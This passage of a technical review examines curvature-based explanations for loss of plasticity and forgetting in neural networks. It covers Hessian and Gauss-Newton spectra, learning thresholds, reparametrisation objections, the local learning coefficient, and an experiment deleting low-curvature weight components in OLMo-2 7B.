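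These tests are severe. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. The tests also switch tasks abruptly, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that gradual changes preserve plasticity.

### The first curvature explanation

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) were the first to attribute the problem to a loss of curvature directions, in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*. They began by looking for counterexamples to earlier explanations. They trained small networks on MNIST images, randomly reshuffling the labels for each task, and varied only the activation function.

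A leaky ReLU network lost plasticity although its parameter updates kept growing, which contradicts the idea that networks stop learning because their updates shrink. A linear network kept learning although its weights grew without limit. With tanh, the rank of the features (the number of independent patterns in the last hidden layer) dropped early, but the network still learned each task. Lewandowski and colleagues also added a penalty that kept the feature rank high, but the error still rose.

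They then measured the effective rank of the Hessian at the start of each task, defined as the smallest number of singular values that make up more than 99% of the total. They estimated it from the empirical Fisher matrix. On a network small enough to calculate the rank exactly, the estimate was close to the exact value for the first few tasks and followed its trend later. In four image benchmarks, including Permuted MNIST and Continual ImageNet, the rank fell when the error at the end of each task rose. When they ran more tasks, the tanh network also lost plasticity, and its Hessian rank fell while its feature rank stayed constant.

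This rank depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. If every eigenvalue shrank tenfold, the rank would stay the same, but learning at the same step size would be ten times slower.

Lewandowski and colleagues justify using the empirical Fisher by arguing that a direction with zero curvature in the Hessian is perpendicular to every example's gradient. That holds for the Gauss-Newton matrix with the usual losses, but not for the Hessian. In the two-weight network with target 1, setting both weights to 1/√3 (about 0.577) gives an output of 1/3. The Hessian then has eigenvalue 0 along (1,1), yet the gradient points along that direction, and gradient descent moves the network towards the right answer. The Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalue 2/3 along the same direction. A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian therefore does not imply that learning has stopped.

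### Curvature at the start of the new task

Since the Hessian depends on the data, a direction with high curvature on an old task can be flat on a new one. Consider a single unit with output v·max(0, wx), where w and v both equal 1. For an old input x = 1, the output is 1 and its derivative with respect to each weight is 1, so the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues are 2 and 0. For a new input x = −1, the output is 0 and stays 0 if either weight changes slightly. Both eigenvalues and both derivatives are then zero, so gradient descent on the new input cannot start to change the unit's output, and the spectrum on the old input does not reveal this.

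Lewandowski et al. and Prakash et al. measure the spectrum on the new task's data before training on it begins. This spectrum describes curvature on the new data at the old weights, so it is compatible with the claim that directions with low curvature on old data are safe to change.

### Which errors disappear in time

Prakash and colleagues explain why small eigenvalues should matter by asking how much error a fixed number of training steps can remove. Let r be the vector of errors (the network's outputs minus their targets) on all examples, and let the loss be ½‖r‖². Let J be the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the parameters, with one row per output. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then works as follows.

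1. The gradient is Jᵀr, so the parameters change by −ηJᵀr.
2. If the network is roughly linear in its parameters, the outputs change by −ηJJᵀr.
3. The new error is r − ηJJᵀr, or (I − ηJJᵀ)r.

The matrix JJᵀ is called the Gram matrix. Each entry is the dot product of the gradients of two outputs, so it measures how much training on one changes the other. Along an eigenvector of JJᵀ with eigenvalue λ, every step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. After K steps, a fraction (1 − ηλ)^K remains. For this to be at most γ, the eigenvalue must satisfy

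λ ≥ (1 − γ^(1/K))/η ≈ −ln γ/(ηK)

With η = 0.01, K = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is 2.30/10, or about 0.23. Most of the error remains along directions with eigenvalues well below this.

| Eigenvalue | Error remaining after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | less than a billionth |
| 0.23 | 10% |
| 0.023 | 79% |
| 0.0023 | 98% |

Because the threshold falls as K grows, a network whose eigenvalues shrink loses only the ability to learn within a given number of steps.

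They call the directions above the threshold fast and the others slow, and derive a condition that any successful training run must meet. At least a fraction γ of the error in the slow directions remains after training, so for the final loss to be at most v, the slow part of the initial error can have length at most √(2v)/γ. Suppose the initial error has length 10, the tolerance v is 0.005 and γ is 0.1. The slow part can then have length at most 1, so at least 99% of the squared error must lie in the fast directions.

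This condition depends on where the new task's error lies, and only indirectly on the number of fast directions. Prakash and colleagues argue that as the fast directions become fewer, a new task's error is less likely to lie almost entirely within them. That is plausible for tasks that have little to do with earlier ones, such as freshly permuted images, but the number of fast directions can be misleading. A few are enough for a task whose error lies along them, and many may not be enough for a task whose error lies largely outside them.

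*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves with a constructed example that a network with many usable directions can still be unable to learn a particular task. The network has 100 possible inputs and features of rank 98, but the last two inputs activate none of its units. The task is to output 1 for one of these two inputs, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. The gradient is exactly zero, so training never changes the weights, whatever the learning rate.

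### From errors to parameter directions

The Gram matrix describes directions in the space of errors, while the Gauss-Newton matrix describes directions in the space of parameters. For squared error, the second is JᵀJ, up to a constant. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. To see this, suppose JJᵀu = λu with λ ≠ 0, and multiply both sides by Jᵀ:

JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu)

Jᵀu cannot be zero, because JJᵀu would then be zero too. So λ is also an eigenvalue of JᵀJ, and Jᵀu is the parameter direction that removes the error u. The same argument in reverse shows that every nonzero eigenvalue of JᵀJ is an eigenvalue of JJᵀ. In the two-weight network at (1,1), J is the row (1,1), so JJᵀ is the number 2, while JᵀJ has the eigenvalues 2 and 0. For other losses, the same proof works after multiplying J by the square root of the loss's curvature in the outputs.

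Most zero eigenvalues therefore do not limit learning. Prakash and colleagues computed the Permuted MNIST spectra on 2,000 images with ten classes, for a network of 2.8 million parameters. The Gauss-Newton matrix can then have at most 18,000 nonzero eigenvalues, nine per image, so more than 99% of its eigenvalues are zero even in a freshly initialised network that learns well. These zeros do not correspond to any part of the error, so only a fall among the remaining 0.6% could slow learning.

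The same count limits what the theory can explain about the measured spectra of the full Hessian. If more than 0.6% of the eigenvalues of a healthy network's Hessian are away from zero, the excess must come from the residual term R, which the argument about shrinking errors does not cover.

### Confident predictions

With cross-entropy, the relevant matrix also depends on how confident the predictions are, which weakens the argument. Prakash and colleagues trained a simplified network on Permuted MNIST. Its output layer was fixed and each hidden unit was permanently on or off for a given image, so J did not change during training. They also prove that if the network is infinitely wide, permuting the pixels leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so no permutation is harder to learn than another.

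In the experiment, the number of Gram eigenvalues above the threshold stayed roughly constant. It fell along with accuracy only when the Gram matrix was weighted by the loss's curvature with respect to the outputs. Since J was fixed, the fall must have come from the weighting, which shrinks as predictions become more confident.

Learning can be fast even when curvature of this kind is low. For example, a model whose only parameter is a score might give the correct one of two answers a probability of 1%. The curvature is then 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the threshold rule predicts that more than 90% of the error will remain. But the slope is −0.99, nearly as steep as it can be, so the 1,000 steps raise the probability to about 80%. The rule fails because the derivation for cross-entropy approximates the loss around a reference point and ignores the slope there, which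 is justified only if that slope is zero.

Extreme confidence can still prevent learning, because the score has to change by more. If it starts at −20, the same 1,000 steps raise it only to about −10, and the model still assigns almost all the probability to the wrong answer. A drop in the weighted eigenvalue count may be a sign of such extreme scores, which would be a different mechanism from the one in the derivation.

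### Eigenvalue counts and later accuracy

For ordinary networks, Prakash and colleagues compared the ε-rank of the Hessian at the start of a task with the accuracy at its end. On Continual ImageNet, with ε = 0.03, tasks that started with a higher ε-rank ended with higher accuracy. A plainly trained network had a broad group of nonzero eigenvalues at task 100, but only a few isolated ones at task 1,400. Higher ε-rank was also associated with higher accuracy on Permuted MNIST.

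On Incremental CIFAR, curvature and the ability to learn were clearly related over the first ten tasks but not across all 20. Prakash and colleagues give two reasons. First, the tasks become harder, so accuracy falls for reasons unrelated to plasticity. Second, most classes in a late task have already been seen in earlier tasks, so the spectrum at the start of that task resembles that of a network that has finished training. Low curvature at that point may mean only that the network already fits most of the data.

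ε = 0.03 also seems far too low for the theory. Prakash and colleagues trained for 20 passes in batches of 100 images, and the best learning rate for plain training on Continual ImageNet was 0.0001. If each task had 1,200 training images, as in the version by Dohare and colleagues, training took 240 steps. With γ = 0.1, the threshold is about 96, or about 10 allowing for the speed-up from momentum. After those 240 steps, about 99% of the error along a direction with eigenvalue 0.03 would remain. The plot is therefore evidence that the breadth of the spectrum is correlated with later accuracy, but it doesn't test the learning threshold.

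Wang and colleagues directly tested how well Hessian rank predicts learning. They saved copies of small networks throughout a long series of tasks and checked, for each pair of copies, whether the one with the higher rank also reduced its loss by a larger fraction on a new task. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Permuted MNIST, 1 step | Permuted MNIST, 100 steps |
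|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian rank | 73% | 75% | 82% | 72% |
| Feature rank | 70% | 70% | 86% | 87% |
| Gradient-based measure | 99% | 98% | 91% | 90% |

Wang and colleagues' gradient-based measure combines the size of the gradient on the new task, relative to the loss, with its consistency across batches. Hessian rank was informative about later learning, but on Permuted MNIST it did worse than the rank of the features, which ignores the labels. The test defined Hessian rank as the number of eigenvalues that account for 99% of the sum of squared eigenvalues. Like the rank in Lewandowski and colleagues' work, this measure is relative, so counting the eigenvalues above a well-chosen absolute threshold might predict better.

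### Comparing the remedies

If a collapsing spectrum causes the loss of plasticity, then keeping the spectrum broad should prevent it. Prakash and colleagues could not compute the Hessian at every step, so they used the K-FAC approximation to find a target that takes less computation. Under K-FAC, the rank of a layer's curvature matrix is the rank of its input covariance times the rank of its gradient covariance. They therefore penalised low effective rank in each layer's inputs. This penalty covers only the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, so they added L2 regularisation to deal with the residual term and called the combination L2-ER.

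They compared it with six alternatives, using five runs each, or ten on Continual ImageNet. Layer normalisation rescales the activations within a layer, and spectral regularisation keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix close to a target. The table shows which methods maintained plasticity.

| | Permuted MNIST | Continual ImageNet | Incremental CIFAR | Slippery Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
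| Plain training | no | no | no | no |
| Feature-rank penalty alone | no | no | no | no |
| L2 alone | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Layer normalisation and L2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Spectral regularisation | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Continual backpropagation | yes | yes | no | yes (with L2) |
| L2-ER | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only L2-ER worked in all four settings. The feature-rank penalty failed in all of them by itself, which fits the theory poorly because this is the part of L2-ER that the argument about the Gauss-Newton matrix motivates. Lewandowski and colleagues had found the same with a different feature-rank penalty. L2, which Prakash and colleagues added to handle what the approximation leaves out, worked in three settings by itself. The rank penalty still seems to contribute something, since the combination also worked on Continual ImageNet, where each part failed separately.

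The spectra are better evidence for the view than the ranking of the methods. In all three image benchmarks, the methods that maintained plasticity, and only those, kept a broad spectrum. The feature-rank penalty alone usually failed to maintain plasticity, but it succeeded in the one Continual ImageNet run for which Prakash and colleagues show its spectrum, and that spectrum stayed broad. The spectrum therefore matched the outcome of the run rather than the method's usual result.

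The ranking also depends on details of the tests. Dohare and colleagues found that L2 kept improving performance over at least 5,000 Continual ImageNet tasks, but they reset the final layer at every task change and trained for 250 passes. Prakash and colleagues did not reset it and trained for 20 passes. On Incremental CIFAR, continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity for Dohare and colleagues but failed for Prakash and colleagues, who had removed the random image transformations and the learning-rate schedule.

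### What the success of L2 proves

The L2 penalty q‖θ‖² has the Hessian 2qI, so it adds 2q to every eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. Prakash and colleagues use this to prove that with a large enough q, every positive eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix corresponds to a positive eigenvalue of the full regularised Hessian. They also say that L2 keeps more eigenvalues above the learning threshold.

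The added curvature contains no information about the task, however, because the penalty pulls every parameter towards zero regardless of the data. Suppose the task's loss along some direction is ½λ(x − 1)², with λ = 0.023, and x starts at 0. With η = 0.01, 1,000 steps bring x to 0.21. Adding a penalty with 2q = 0.23 raises the eigenvalue to 0.253, above the threshold of 0.23, so the ε-rank goes up by one. But the penalty also moves the minimum from 1 to 0.023/0.253, or 0.09. After 1,000 steps x has reached only 0.08, so the network learns less than half as much along this direction even though it now counts as fast.

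In practice, the added curvature is much smaller than in this example. The best version of L2-ER used q = 0.001 in all four settings, which raises each eigenvalue by 0.002. An increase that small has little effect on a count with a threshold of 0.03. It is probably also too small for the proof, which requires 2q to exceed the size of the residual term R minus the smallest positive Gauss-Newton eigenvalue. Since R grows with the network's errors, it is likely to be large when a new task begins.

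A better test is whether L2 and similar penalties preserve curvature in the task's own loss. Lewandowski and colleagues measured this by leaving the penalty out when they computed the Hessian rank. They found that penalties that keep the weights, or their distribution, close to initialization preserved both the rank and the ability to learn. The penalties therefore affect the task's curvature by changing which weights the network ends up with.

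L2 regularisation could also preserve plasticity for other reasons, so its success is not specific evidence for the curvature explanation. Dohare and colleagues attribute its effect to small weights. *FIRE* (2026) emphasises rising sharpness on new data, the opposite of lost curvature. In *SingularClip*, Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) attribute the loss of plasticity to increasingly uneven singular values in the weight matrices.

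Prakash and colleagues have no results for language models yet, but Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested weight decay, which is closely related to L2, on models of up to 4 billion parameters in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Models pretrained with decay stronger than the usual 0.1 performed better after fine-tuning on new tasks. In the longest training run, a setting of 0.3 gave a worse model than 0.1 at the end of pretraining but a better one after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

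Han and colleagues attribute the benefit of stronger weight decay to representations that are easier to separate linearly, changes in the attention matrices and less overfitting. Their explanation doesn't involve curvature. Their optimiser applies weight decay as a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss, so the decay adds nothing directly to the loss's Hessian. They measured performance after fine-tuning but not the spectrum at its start, so their results don't show whether stronger decay also kept more of the eigenvalues large.

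## The view that a spectrum at one point says little about either

Both views rely on the spectrum at one set of weights to predict what later training will do. Sceptics doubt that it can support such predictions, because networks that compute the same function can have very different eigenvalues, moving along a direction with zero curvature can still raise the loss, and the curvature changes as the weights move.

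### Rescaling the weights

In the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input. The Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0 at the first point, and 100.01 and 0 at the second. Moving 0.1 along the steep direction raises the loss by about 0.01 at the first point and 0.5 at the second.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that the same thing happens in any network of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Multiplying z by a positive number α multiplies the output by α, so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the function unchanged. Let D be the diagonal matrix with 1/α for each weight in the first layer and α for each weight in the second. The gradient g becomes Dg, and the Hessian H becomes DHD. A suitable α can make the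 largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n parameters, then for any threshold, some network that makes the same predictions has at least r − n eigenvalues above it. That network's ε-rank could therefore be far higher. Rescaling cannot create or remove eigenvalues of exactly zero, because D is invertible and so DHD has the same rank as H. The objection therefore applies to eigenvalues that are small but not zero, like those in the power-law tail that Meterez and colleagues measured.

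Dinh and colleagues made this argument against the idea that flat minima generalise better. Generalisation depends only on the function a network computes, but the speed of learning also depends on its weights. Suppose both two-weight networks must now output 2, and the learning rate is 0.01. One step of gradient descent raises the output from 1 to 1.02 for the network at (1, 1), and to 2.0002 for the network at (10, 0.1). The second network learns faster, as its larger eigenvalue predicts. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) makes the related point that rescaling also changes the gradient, so the objection would count equally against training by gradient descent.

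The objection is harder to dismiss for retention. The rise in the old loss is ½ΔᵀHΔ, which stays the same if the move Δ is rescaled along with the weights. An eigenvalue therefore predicts forgetting only when combined with an estimate of how far training will move that particular network's weights.

Training also reaches some equivalent networks more often than others. Very small gradient steps change w₁² and w₂² by almost the same amount, so their difference stays nearly constant. To end at (10, 0.1), the network would have to start with a difference of about 100. Gradient descent with step size η also cannot settle where the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. Meterez and colleagues cite work by Cohen and colleagues in which the largest eigenvalue typically climbed to this limit during full-batch training and then oscillated around it. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized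 towards flat minima* (2024) finds both effects in networks without nonlinear units. The minima of these networks can be arbitrarily sharp if one layer's weights are small enough, but training favours flat ones.

These replies make it safer to compare eigenvalues within one training run, but they don't help much when comparing networks trained with different learning rates or weight decay, because those settings affect the spectrum's overall scale.

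### What relative curvature removes

A common remedy is to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) studies measures that, for small moves, reduce to the matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|. Its eigenvalues give the curvature for percentage changes in the weights. At (10, 0.1), this scaling multiplies the Hessian's entries 0.01, 1 and 100 by 100, 1 and 0.01, so every entry becomes 1 and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, as they are at (1, 1).

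Relative curvature therefore removes differences that come from multiplying some weights and dividing others. It also hides the difference in learning speed, because gradient descent does not change weights by percentages. The matrix used to predict learning should match the optimiser, which means the ordinary Hessian for plain gradient descent and the Hessian after Adam's rescaling for Adam. Adam's rescaling removes only part of the difference. If Adam's running estimates are proportional to the gradient sizes for the new target, the top eigenvalue is 2 at (1,1) and 10.1 at (10, 0.1), a fivefold difference instead of the fiftyfold one in the ordinary Hessian.

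The effective dimension can be corrected in a similar way. With a scale of t = 1 for both weights, it is 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1). *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) argues that rescaling the weights changes the model unless the regularisation is rescaled too. If t is rescaled separately for each weight, the effective dimension is 0.67 at both points. Most training, though, applies the same weight decay to all weights, which treats the two networks differently.

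Relative curvature still depends on how confident a classifier is. Scaling up the last layer makes predictions more confident without changing which answer the classifier prefers. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that relative curvature then keeps falling towards zero after the classifier has fitted every training example. Dividing the raw scores by their spread removes this effect.

Attention, the part of a transformer that lets tokens exchange information, allows other parameter changes that leave the function intact. Its scores depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so one can mix the columns of the first and undo the mixing in the second. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue in *Hide & Seek* that existing measures fail on transformers because they ignore these richer symmetries.

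*Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the gradient never has a component along a symmetry direction, because the loss is constant there. In a small attention model, the measured share of the gradient along such directions was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, compared with 35% for random numbers. The proof also holds for any new task that uses the same outputs. Changing the weights along these directions does no harm and doesn't help the network learn, so it would be a mistake to count them as spare capacity. But there are too few of them to explain most of the tail. An attention head with 64 dimensions in a model of width 4,096 has 4,096 of them among the 524,288 weights of its query and key matrices, or less than 1%.

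One could go further and ask for a measure that depends only on the function. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) represents the choice of distance measure between parameters as a matrix M. If M changes with the coordinates, the eigenvalues of M⁻¹H are the same in any coordinate system. They can still differ between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), however, and the paper explicitly leaves such symmetries aside.

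Using the Fisher matrix F as M would make them alike, since F measures distance by the change in the network's output. But F has no inverse in networks with more parameters than the data determine. Even when F has an inverse, H equals F at a perfect fit with the usual losses, so M⁻¹H is the identity matrix and every eigenvalue is 1. No direction is then steeper or flatter than any other. Any useful ranking of directions therefore has to refer to the weights, and so to some assumption about how training will move them.

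Most tests of these corrected measures concern generalisation. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, compared 110 minima of a small image network and found that a relative measure predicted generalisation better than the ordinary Hessian did. For 56 vision transformers, Andriushchenko and colleagues found correlations close to zero or negative. Da Silva and colleagues report strong correlations for transformers once they account for the symmetries of attention. These results suggest that the choice of correction matters a lot, but none of the tests measured forgetting or the ability to learn a new task.

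### Effects beyond second order

Moving the two-weight network along its flat direction, from (1, 1) to (1+s, 1−s), changes its output to 1 − s² and raises the loss to ½s⁴. The Hessian at (1, 1) does not capture this fourth-order increase.

| s | Loss along the flat direction | Loss when both weights rise by s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The flat direction is much safer at every distance in the table, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of 441 to 9. Whether this matters depends on the network and on how far training moves the weights. In Maddox and colleagues' spiral classifier, for example, even long moves along flat directions changed no labels.

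In this network, one can also move without raising the loss by following the curve w₁w₂ = 1 instead of a straight line. For example, the point (1.5, 0.667) fits the data perfectly. The Hessian of the loss x² + y⁴ at x = y = 0 also has eigenvalues 2 and 0, but there every move in y raises the loss, even along a curved path. The spectrum at one point is therefore not enough to tell a valley of perfect solutions from a bowl with a very flat bottom.

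### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for singular models, which include neural networks. A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues at any parameter value, and singular otherwise.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the theory to a single trained network. Consider all the parameters near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss there, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks towards zero,

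V(ε) ≈ C · ε^LLC

where C is a constant and the exponent LLC is the local learning coefficient. (Some minima add a factor that depends on log ε.) A lower coefficient means that more of the neighbourhood keeps the loss low.

Along a direction where the loss is x², the loss stays below ε while |x| is below ε^(1/2), so the direction contributes ½ to the coefficient. Where the loss is y⁴, |y| must be below ε^(1/4), so the direction contributes ¼. A direction in which the loss is constant contributes nothing. The bowl x² + y⁴ therefore has a coefficient of ¾, and the two-weight network at (1,1) has ½, although the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue in both cases. A regular model with d parameters has a coefficient of d/2.

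Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of variables leave the coefficient unchanged. It is therefore also ½ at (10, 0.1), so the rescaling objection does not apply to it.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that the rank of the Hessian at a minimum is at most twice the coefficient.

1. Let the Hessian have rank r. Near the minimum, one can choose new coordinates u and v so that the loss, measured from its minimum, is ‖u‖² + R(v). Here u has r coordinates, and R(v) is never negative and has no second-order terms.
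2. The r coordinates in u contribute r/2 to the coefficient.
3. Adding R(v) can only raise the loss, so it can only reduce the volume of parameters with a low loss. The coefficient is therefore at least r/2.

The rank and the coefficient differ when a network has unused units. One of their examples is a linear network with three inputs, two hidden units, ten outputs and 26 weights, which has to learn a function that needs only one hidden unit. In one perfect solution, all the weights into and out of the second unit are zero. The Hessian then has 12 positive eigenvalues, while twice the coefficient is 14. Changing only the weights into the unit or only the weights out of it has no effect, but changing both alters the output. This affects the loss only at fourth order, so the eigenvalue count does not reflect it. Gradient descent also cannot change these weights, because each set has a zero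 gradient while the other set is zero.

The coefficient is a single number for a whole neighbourhood, so it does not identify which directions are free to change. It also depends on the data. A low value on old data suggests a lot of room for harmless change, but it does not show whether a new task would use that room.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume V(ε) directly in a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient from random moves around the trained weights w*. Their sampler takes gradient steps on random batches, adds noise to each step and pulls the weights back towards w*. If it runs long enough with small steps, it visits weights w with a probability proportional to

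exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

where n is the number of examples, β is 1/log n, and γ sets the strength of the pull. The estimate of the coefficient is nβ times the average rise in loss over the visited weights.

When the pull is weak, the average rise along a direction with loss ½λx² is 1/(2nβ) for any λ, so the direction adds ½ to the estimate. Along a direction with loss y⁴, the average rise is 1/(4nβ), which adds ¼. The estimate works here because these amounts equal the directions' contributions to the true coefficient.

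Because of the pull towards w*, the estimate depends on a choice of scale, as the effective dimension does. With a quadratic loss, a direction with eigenvalue λ adds ½λ/(λ + t) to the estimate, where t = γ/(nβ), so the total is exactly half the effective dimension at scale t. Rescaling the weights can therefore change the estimate.

Muta and Imaizumi compared the estimate with the Hessian's eigenvalues in small networks with three inputs and up to five hidden layers, with weights chosen so that the output was always zero. In networks with GELU units, which are similar to ReLU but smooth, the eigenvalues decayed gradually, with no clear cutoff. The number of large eigenvalues was roughly at most twice the estimate. They suggest using the estimate to decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero.

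The estimate does not fully avoid arbitrary thresholds. The experiments used n = 1,024 and γ = 1, which makes t about 0.007, so eigenvalues far below 0.007 add little to the estimate. The theorem guarantees that the true coefficient is at least half the rank, but the estimate can be lower. With ReLU units, which violate the theorem's smoothness assumption, the results did not clearly support the bound.

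Estimates of the learning coefficient are hard to check for realistic networks. Lau and colleagues found their method accurate on linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, for which theory gives the exact coefficient. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses such networks as a benchmark for sampling methods. According to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), the sampler is not guaranteed to converge, and tuning it can take a lot of computation. The paper's own method gives exact answers, but only for models with two parameters.

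Still, the estimates behave sensibly in practice. In a ResNet-18 image network trained on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues reduced forgetting with a training regime that also included a high initial learning rate and small batches. Together, these results fit the idea that a lower coefficient leaves more room for harmless change, but Lau and colleagues did not test forgetting.

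### How long a local model holds

Even an accurate spectrum goes out of date as the weights move. When the two-weight network moves from (1,1) to (1.5, 0.5), the curvature along (1,−1) rises from 0 to 0.75, and the steep eigenvector of the Gauss-Newton matrix turns by 27 degrees. A method that still treated (1,−1) as free would move the network partly along a steep direction. Springer and colleagues argue that curvature can similarly turn fine-tuning towards sensitive directions.

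Besides the quadratic approximation, Meterez and colleagues tested a linearised one on their language model. It replaces the network's outputs with linear functions of the parameters but keeps the cross-entropy loss. The table gives the percentage of the whole training run for which each approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10%. Each test covered a tenth of the run, so the maximum is 10%.

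| Starting point in the run | Linearised, 1 sequence per step | Linearised, 64 | Linearised, 1,024 | Quadratic, 1 | Quadratic, 64 | Quadratic, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
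| 100% | 10.0 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 5.8 |

This is a good answer to the sceptics for the last fifth of training, where the quadratic model held for 5% to 10% of the run. Their objection stands for early training, when both approximations failed almost immediately. Part of the improvement probably comes from the learning rate, which fell to a tenth of its peak by the end, so the weights moved less in the later tests. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model but uses its own learning rate, and a high one could considerably shorten the period over which the quadratic model holds.

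The midpoint results are the hardest to explain from eigenvalues alone. The spectrum changed little between the midpoint and the end of training, yet the quadratic model that started at the midpoint lasted for less than 2% of the run. Evidently the eigenvectors, the gradient or the higher-order terms can change while the eigenvalues stay about the same. The linearised model, which allows the curvature of the softmax to change, lasted longer than the quadratic model, which does not. This suggests that changes in the network's confidence were partly responsible. Meterez and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

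A spectrum also omits the gradient g, so it does not show how much there is to learn in each direction. In the quadratic model, the loss that training can still remove along an eigenvector u with eigenvalue λ is (uᵀg)²/(2λ). Meterez and colleagues estimated this removable loss at the end of training, after Adam's rescaling. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, it fell with rank i roughly as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2). Between rank 100,000 and rank 10 million, the eigenvalues fell by a factor of about 80, but the removable loss per direction fell by a factor of only about 2. Much of what the model could still learn therefore lay in directions with small eigenvalues, where learning is slow.

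Finally, the test measured the average loss on ordinary text, which can hide large errors in a particular behaviour. Suppose the loss falls by 0.05 during a test and the test allows the prediction to be off by 0.005. If one token in 10,000 belongs to a refusal of a harmful request, the predicted loss on those tokens could be wrong by as much as 50 without the test failing. An increase in loss of that size would make a nearly certain refusal practically impossible. Errors on different kinds of text can also cancel in the average. To find out whether a local model predicts if refusals survive fine-tuning, one would have to repeat the test on examples of refusals while the network trains on the fine-tuning data.

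## Do low-curvature directions hold earlier knowledge?

Moving a network along a flat direction barely changes the average loss on old data, but it can still erase something that only a few examples depend on. Merullo and colleagues looked for such knowledge by deleting the low-curvature part of some of a language model's weights. The model lost nearly all the text it had memorised and some of its facts and arithmetic, but it could still do logical reasoning.

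### Deleting the flat part of the weights

The experiment used OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public, so the researchers could search that data for passages the model had memorised. They gave it 64 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly.

The researchers estimated curvature with K-FAC on about 20 million tokens. Each weight matrix W is a sum of components c·uvᵀ along the K-FAC directions uvᵀ, where c = uᵀWv. They kept the highest-curvature components that together accounted for 60% of the matrix's total curvature and deleted the rest. They did this to two weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers.

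| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Memorised historical quotes | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| PopQA (facts) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA with the relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

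In the main selection of benchmarks, logical reasoning kept 95–106% of its score, open-book questions 93–99%, closed-book facts 74–86% and mathematics 66–74%. Some other tests fell outside these ranges, such as multistep arithmetic, which dropped from 29.2% to 11.6%. The two TriviaQA results suggest that the edit mainly damaged stored facts, since the model could still answer most of the questions when the prompt contained the answer. Much of the damage to mathematics seems to have come from arithmetic. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

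The model also used the deleted directions for ordinary text. Deleting them raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, from 19.0 to 22.8, which corresponds to a 0.18 increase in average loss.

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original model on questions linking companies to their chief executives, but changed by only a few points on questions about a country's largest city. The evidence that rarity caused the difference is indirect, because the researchers ranked the types of fact by how an earlier OLMo model represented them, which is only a rough guide to how often they occur in the training text.

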